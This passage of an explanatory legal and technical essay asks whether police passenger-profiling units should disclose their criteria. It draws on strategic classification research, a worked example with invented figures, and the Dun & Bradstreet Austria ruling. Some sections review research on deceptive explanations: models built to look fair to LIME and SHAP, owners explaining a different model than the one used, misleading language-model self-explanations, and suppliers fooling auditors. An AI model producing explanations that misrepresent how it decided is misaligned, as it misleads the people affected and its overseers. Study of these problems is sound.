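Computer scientists study this question under the name "strategic classification". *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) compares a decision-maker who publishes each new rule with one who hides it, leaving people to guess it from a weighted average of the earlier rules.

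Hiding the rule can make the decision-maker less accurate. In some situations it multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how long people remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, the worst case is ten times as high. A decision-maker who publishes a rule can predict how people will respond and choose the rule accordingly. This is harder when people have to guess the rule. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) calls the difference in error between hiding and publishing the rule the "price of opacity".

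These results do not transfer easily to an airport. They describe the worst case, and they assume that the decision-maker learns after each decision whether it was right. The unit learns this only for passengers whom officers search, so it might not notice that couriers had adapted to a published rule. The theory refutes the claim that secrecy always helps, but a court cannot use it to determine whether secrecy helps in Nora's case.

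### A worked example: four levels of disclosure

The numbers in this example are invented. A million passengers fly to Nora's airport in ten months, and 100 of them are couriers. The unit has replaced her rule with a points system. A booking gets 40 points for cash payment, 20 for a one-way ticket, 10 for no checked bag and 70 for three or more short trips on the same route in the past six months. The system flags every passenger whose booking has at least 70 points.

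If the unit discloses nothing, the system flags 80 couriers and 400 other passengers. Thirty of the couriers have made so many trips that the system would flag them however they paid. The other 50 paid cash for a one-way ticket and checked no bag, which adds up to exactly 70 points.

Of the 400 innocent passengers, 60 have a mistake in their data, such as a card payment that the travel agent entered as cash. Another 100 have accurate data but can prove an innocent reason for what they did, for instance with a bank's letter about a blocked card. The software added up the points wrongly for ten more. The remaining 230 have nothing to correct and merely resemble couriers.

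Suppose the unit gives flagged passengers more and more information, and couriers hear about it:

- **The data used.** Passengers see what the system recorded about their payment, ticket, baggage and past trips, and find the 60 mistakes. Couriers have to guess what counts, and five of them guess well enough to escape.
- **The main reason.** Passengers also learn, for example, that they scored highly mainly because they paid cash, so another 100 can explain themselves. Couriers now know that a card would help, but they do not want to leave a trace. In all, 15 escape.
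- **The full rule and its threshold.** Passengers find the ten wrong sums. Couriers see that checking a bag brings them down to 60 points, which costs almost nothing, and 45 escape.

| What the unit discloses | Couriers flagged, out of 100 | Errors that passengers can correct, out of 400 flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 80 | 0 |
| The data used | 75 | 60 |
| The data and the main reason | 65 | 160 |
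| The full rule and its threshold | 35 | 170 |

If the police disclose the data, they miss five more couriers, and 60 people can correct an error. If they also disclose the main reason, they miss another ten couriers and help another 100 people. Publishing the full rule would make them miss a further 30 couriers and help only ten more people. The police could defend keeping the points and the threshold secret, but would find it much harder to defend withholding the data. The case for disclosing the main reason depends on how one weighs a missed courier against ten people whom officers might otherwise search again on their next flight.

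The result depends on the assumptions. If couriers could easily buy anonymous prepaid cards, 45 might escape as soon as they heard the main reason, and disclosing it would let as many escape as publishing everything. If the ring hired new couriers with no past trips, the unit would miss some of the other 30 too. The table also leaves out people who never complain but would benefit if a court struck down a discriminatory criterion. A police force that relies on the evasion argument should be able to give a judge its own estimates of these figures.

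Experiments with simulated behaviour also favour partial disclosure. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) modelled a decision-maker who must reveal part of a rule, for example a range for each weight. Results were best with an intermediate amount of uncertainty. Publishing the weights and hiding only the threshold had a limited effect. However, the simulated people changed their behaviour only if the change was certain to work, whereas a smuggler may take a chance.

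### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation?

The leading judgment on explaining automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

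The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then gave CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she already had enough information, and CK challenged that decision in court.

The Vienna court suspected that the company had given her false information, because the score it had sent her indicated very good credit standing. An expert told the judges that she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this.

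The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. If the company's actual assessment differed from what it had told her, it must explain the difference.

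A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must find a simple way to explain the decision, however complex its system is.

The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough. Such an explanation tells a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, CK could understand "With two more years at your current address, you would have passed" without seeing any mathematics.

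If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what CK may see. An Austrian provision excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a Member State may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

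### What carries over to the police?

Nora cannot rely on the judgment directly. The Law Enforcement Directive contains no right to information about the logic involved. The Court also derived CK's right partly from her right to contest a fully automated decision, but a member of staff reviewed Nora's match.

Some of the reasoning does not depend on the GDPR, however. The ruling on passenger data requires the authorities to make sure Nora can understand how the criteria work. They could hardly meet this duty by sending her source code, or escape it because their model is complicated. A court could also use *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to interpret "clear and meaningful explanations" in Article 86 of the AI Act.

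The procedure for secrets suits police cases well because the supervisory authority already has access to the information it needs, and judges must be able to examine secret grounds. The ban on fixing the result in advance supports Nora's argument against a law that closes a whole category of police files. That support is limited because the Directive expressly provides for "categories of processing", while the GDPR article at issue does not.

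The type of explanation is the hardest part to transfer from credit scoring to policing. A competitor gains little from learning that CK would have passed with a different address history, but a smuggler who learns that Nora would have passed with a card can use that to evade the system. The police therefore have a better reason than a credit agency to withhold a counterfactual explanation, although they should have to convince an authority or a judge of it.

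### How a counterfactual can mislead, or reveal too much

An explanation such as "If you had paid by card, the system would not have flagged you" is short and may be true. But several such statements can be true at once, and whoever gives the explanation can choose which one to give.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a woman whose loan application fails. The lender tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have succeeded as a man. The unit could similarly tell Nora that a checked bag would have changed the result, without mentioning that another nationality would have too.

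Hinns and colleagues found that honest explanations vary so much that an outside auditor would rarely notice a cherry-picked one, even with full access to the procedure. A provider can also look at all the candidate explanations first and then announce a standard that selects the one it prefers. The researchers recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cheating afterwards. For the police, this would mean fixing the method of choosing a counterfactual explanation before anyone is flagged, and letting the supervisory authority see the alternatives.

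An exact counterfactual can also reveal a threshold. If the unit tells Nora that it would not have flagged her had she booked eight days before departure instead of seven, smugglers who hear of it can use that information to decide when to book. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that, for a model that adds up weighted features, a single exact counterfactual can reveal the whole rule, depending on how the smallest change is measured. Their proof assumes that every feature can take any numerical value, which is not true of a feature such as payment by cash or card.

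Explaining some systems is riskier than explaining others. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of what explanations reveal about models and the people in their training data. No type of explanation was always unsafe; the danger depends on what the explanation reveals, how an attacker gets it and what the attacker already knows. Many of the attacks they reviewed involve asking a system for large numbers of results. This is harder at an airport, where each attempt requires a ticket and a traveller, though members of a ring could still compare the letters they receive.

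The police can reduce the risk of evasion by leaving out the numbers. They can tell Nora that an earlier booking could have changed the result but not tell her the cut-off. She does not need the cut-off to explain why she booked late.

### Are explanations of learned models true?

The police can read which conditions of a written rule a booking met, but they usually need a second program to estimate which features mattered in a learned model's result. Two common methods are LIME, which makes many small changes to a case and fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP, which averages each feature's contribution across different combinations of features. An explanation is "faithful" if it accurately describes how the model behaved in the case being explained.

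Faithfulness varies with the task. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports how often explanations of many models failed a faithfulness test. On housing data, SHAP and LIME each failed in 6% of cases. On wine-quality data, SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%. If explanations of police flags also failed 20% of the time, 80 of the 400 innocent passengers in the worked example would receive an explanation that failed the test.

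*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that an explanation can pass one accepted test of faithfulness and fail another, so passing one test does not settle whether it is faithful. Suppose a model flags anyone who paid cash or used a certain travel agent. Nora did both, and the police tell her only about the cash. The sufficiency test keeps only the feature that the explanation names, and the explanation passes because the cash alone still triggers the flag. The comprehensiveness test removes that feature, and the explanation fails because the model still flags Nora for using the agent.

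An expert who changes only "cash" to "card" and sees that the flag remains could wrongly conclude that the cash played no part. Nora needs an explanation that passes both tests. Otherwise, she may disprove the only reason she was given and still be flagged for another she was never told about.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test for an explanation depends on its purpose. They studied the notices American lenders must send to rejected applicants, which have to list the "principal reasons" for the rejection. The law and the form of the notice settled some questions about how to test a bank's proposed explanation method, but left others open. A court reviewing a police explanation would face the same choices.

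Explanations can also be deliberately false. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research in which a model discriminated while the explanation methods LIME and SHAP consistently produced explanations that looked fair. These methods test artificial variations of a case, so a developer can build a model that treats those variations fairly but discriminates against real people.

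Secrecy makes cheating even easier because, as *ExpProof* (2025) points out, the owner of a confidential model can make decisions with one model and explain another. The paper proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The police could then prove that an explanation came from the model that flagged Nora while keeping the model secret, but the proof would not improve a poor explanation.

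A police force might instead ask a language model to explain its own assessment. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations help, on average, to predict how the model will behave, but about 7% of those from the most advanced models tested were so misleading that every model that used them made the wrong prediction. For two small models, the figure was about 15%. That may be good enough for a developer looking for faults, but a judge has to know whether the particular explanation in front of her is misleading.

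The police therefore face a trade-off when they choose a system. They can explain a short rule truthfully, but a smuggler can use the explanation to avoid being flagged. A large model is harder to evade, but it may be impossible to reliably explain to Nora why it flagged her.

### Could the police explain later, or to someone else?

The police could disclose their criteria after they stop using them, instead of explaining a flag to Nora at once. This suits criteria that are used only briefly, such as a tip about a travel agent. It works less well for cash payments, which the unit may look for for years, because last year's rule would reveal this year's. Another risk, based on the model by Shao and colleagues, is that people who know only old rules may behave less predictably than people who know the current one.

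If the explanation comes late, officers may already have searched Nora every time she flew. It could still help her claim compensation, if the time limit for suing runs from the day she receives it and the logs still exist.

An independent audit protects the criteria better and can reveal discrimination that no single traveller could detect, but auditors can be deceived. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reviews research on suppliers that alter a model's outputs for an auditor, and cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Auditors of a police system should therefore send test bookings that the unit cannot recognise and compare the results with its stored logs. Even an audit without deception would not tell Nora whether her own data were wrong.

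The police could also publish a summary. Cofone and Strandburg argue that authorities can usually reveal what a system predicts and where its data come from, because the people it assesses cannot change either. Luca's force could disclose that its model predicts arrests as a proxy for violence. People could then object that arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, but violent people would not learn how to get off the list.

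The passenger information unit could publish how many people it flagged, how many matches its reviewers rejected and how often a search found something. It should give these figures separately for each rule, without naming the rule's conditions. Nora's lawyer could use a figure such as "Rule 17 led to 300 searches last year, and officers found something in five of them" to challenge the rule, and it would be of little use to a smuggler.
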